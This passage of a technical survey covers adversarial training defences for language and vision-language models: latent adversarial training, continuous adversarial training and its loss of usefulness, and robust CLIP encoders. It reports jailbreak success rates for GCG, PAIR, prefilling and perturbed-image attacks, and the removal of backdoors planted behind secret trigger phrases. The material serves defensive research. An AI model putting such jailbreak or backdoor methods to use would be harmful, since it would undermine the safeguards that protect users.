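Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation deeper into the network. Write the model as g(f(x)), where f computes the activations at some hidden layer and g the rest. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, train the weights to minimise

loss( g(f(x) + δ*), s ), where δ* minimises loss( g(f(x) + δ), h ).

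They perturb four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and only at the prompt's token positions. They reason that hidden layers represent more abstract features, so an attack there may reach the mechanisms behind a harmful behaviour. On Llama 3, a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original model. This penalty compares two networks on the same input, unlike the KL term in TRADES, which compares one network's predictions on two inputs.

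| Llama-3-8B | Harmless requests answered | MMLU accuracy | GCG success | PAIR success | Prefilling success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 63.8% | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% |
| Refusal training, no perturbations | 100% | 63.9% | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| With embedding and latent perturbations | 99.8% | 61.3% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% |

Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement under GCG and prefilling, but it made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. Adding the perturbations reversed that increase in vulnerability. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of latent perturbations from that of embedding perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model with handwritten prompts in ordinary language.

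On Llama 2, their method took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, and the GPU figure is closer to the practical saving. The model trained with their method answered 96.2% of harmless requests, and their R2D2 model answered 93.8%, so training on discrete attacks does not necessarily cause the severe over-refusal that Xhonneux and colleagues saw.

Backdoors test the second substitution more directly. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models trained to behave harmfully whenever a secret phrase appeared, and applied preference training that never included the phrase. Ordinary preference training removed little or none of the harmful behaviour, but adding latent perturbations greatly reduced it in all five models. The method was hard to tune, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

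### The loss of usefulness

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) applied CAT to six models with ε = 0.05. They attacked each model five times with each of 100 harmful prompts. The win rate is the length-corrected share of ordinary answers that a judge model preferred to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

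| Model | GCG success, before → after | PAIR success, before → after | Win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
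| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

Every attack rate in the table fell, but every win rate also fell, by 14 to 75 points. Much of this damage does not show up on multiple-choice tests. In experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT lowered MMLU accuracy by less than four points.

Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values. It raised the win rate to 65.1% on Vicuna and 29.1% on Mistral, with slightly weaker robustness under most attacks. On Llama-3.1, it lowered the win rate to 29.7%. Fu and Wang also gave the refusal term a fifth of the weight it had in CAT, which could by itself explain the gains. Varying the strength of the new penalty made little difference.

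*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some discrete attacks to training on continuous attacks and takes about as long to run as CAT.

### Robust image encoders

Many vision-language models, such as LLaVA, pass an image through CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million captioned images, and feed the resulting vectors to a language model. An attacker can perturb the pixels directly, so training can use the same perturbation set that is available to the attacker. The usual defence replaces CLIP's encoder with a robust one.

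TeCoA fine-tunes the encoder by PGD training on ImageNet, with the similarity between an image's vector and the text vector of each class name as the class scores. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, object that this can distort the vectors for everything outside the ImageNet classes. Their method, FARE, uses no labels. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one, FARE minimises

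max over x′ in B(x, ε) of ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖².

This method resembles adversarial logit pairing, except that the target comes from a frozen copy of the network. Two passes through ImageNet were enough, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. Because the vectors for clean images change little, the new encoder can be used in LLaVA without retraining LLaVA.

Attacks at 4/255 made LLaVA with its original encoder output an exact sentence of the attacker's choice in all 150 attempts. None succeeded when LLaVA used a FARE or TeCoA encoder trained at that radius. However, LLaVA with FARE more often reported objects that were not in the image, and its score on a test for this error fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

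A robust encoder also limits jailbreaks that use perturbed images. With LLaVA's original encoder, perturbations of size 16/255 raised the number of harmful prompts the model answered from 12 to 24 out of 40. With the FARE encoder, the number rose only from 13 to 15. FARE reduces the attack's effect but does not train the language model to refuse harmful prompts.

FARE holds up less well against stronger attacks. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared it with an encoder of the same size that was adversarially trained throughout its pretraining on web images and captions. Caption scores measure agreement with human captions, and the attack radius is 8/255.

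| Encoder | Adversarial training of LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| CLIP | Yes | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| FARE | No | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially pretrained | No | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Adversarially pretrained | Yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

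Under a weaker version of the attack, FARE's caption score rose from 13.0 to 39.0. The second row shows that adversarial training of the whole system fails if it starts from ordinary CLIP. This training updated only the language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder, so it could not repair the image vectors. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also updated the encoder, at a low learning rate, and the model still collapsed.

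Wang and colleagues pretrained their own robust encoder on about 5.8 billion samples, which took a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 was 60.0%, compared with 35.4% for FARE, and its clean accuracy was also higher. The encoder is larger than FARE's and uses larger images, so the gain doesn't come from adversarial pretraining alone. Malik and colleagues' comparison at equal size is better evidence for the effect of adversarial pretraining.

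Robustness to small pixel changes does not necessarily help with other changes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested encoders on natural variation in images and found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. CLIP also has a text encoder, and Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) extended adversarial fine-tuning to it in *Robustness in Both Domains*.

### How much of the two-class theory applies

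TeCoA is the closest to the earlier theory, since it uses cross-entropy over a fixed set of classes and tests on the same kind of ball. Schlarmann and colleagues proved a different kind of bound for FARE. If an image's vector has length r and moves by d, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 2d/r. For r = 10 and d = 0.5, that is 0.1, so the predicted class can't change if its similarity exceeds all others by more than 0.2. The bound covers classification by similarity but not the text that a language model writes about the image.

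For language models, a version of the upper-bound argument still holds inside the ball. If −ln p(s | x + δ) is at most 0.05 for every allowed δ, the model gives the exact refusal s at least 95% of the time. But applying this argument requires an attack that makes the refusal as unlikely as possible, whereas CAT's attack makes one particular harmful answer as likely as possible. Xhonneux and colleagues left the first attack to future work.

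The two attacks would be equivalent if s and h were the only possible answers. The bracket in the refusal term would then be −α, where α = ln p(s) − ln p(h) is a margin, and maximising p(h) would minimise α. With many possible answers, a perturbation can instead make a differently worded harmful answer likely, and CAT's attack may miss it, much as an attack on cross-entropy can miss an error when there are three or more classes. Frank and Niles-Weed's consistency theorem doesn't cover this loss even with two answers, because it requires a nonnegative loss.

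None of these arguments deals with the second substitution. Fu and Wang offer the first theoretical account of it, for a simplified transformer without nonlinear attention that learns linear regression from N examples in its prompt. The attacker shifts the last M examples by up to ρ each. Their bound on the squared error under attack is of order

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴), plus a constant,

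where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix after training. For fixed singular values, a larger training radius ε lowers the bound, though never below the constant.

This model leaves out what makes text difficult, because its inputs are real-valued vectors and its embedding is linear. A shift of size ρ in the input therefore moves the embedding by at most σ_max·ρ, and if ε ≥ σ_max·ρ, the training ball contains every attack the theory covers. Actual suffix attacks add tokens, so they lie outside CAT's perturbation set at any radius.
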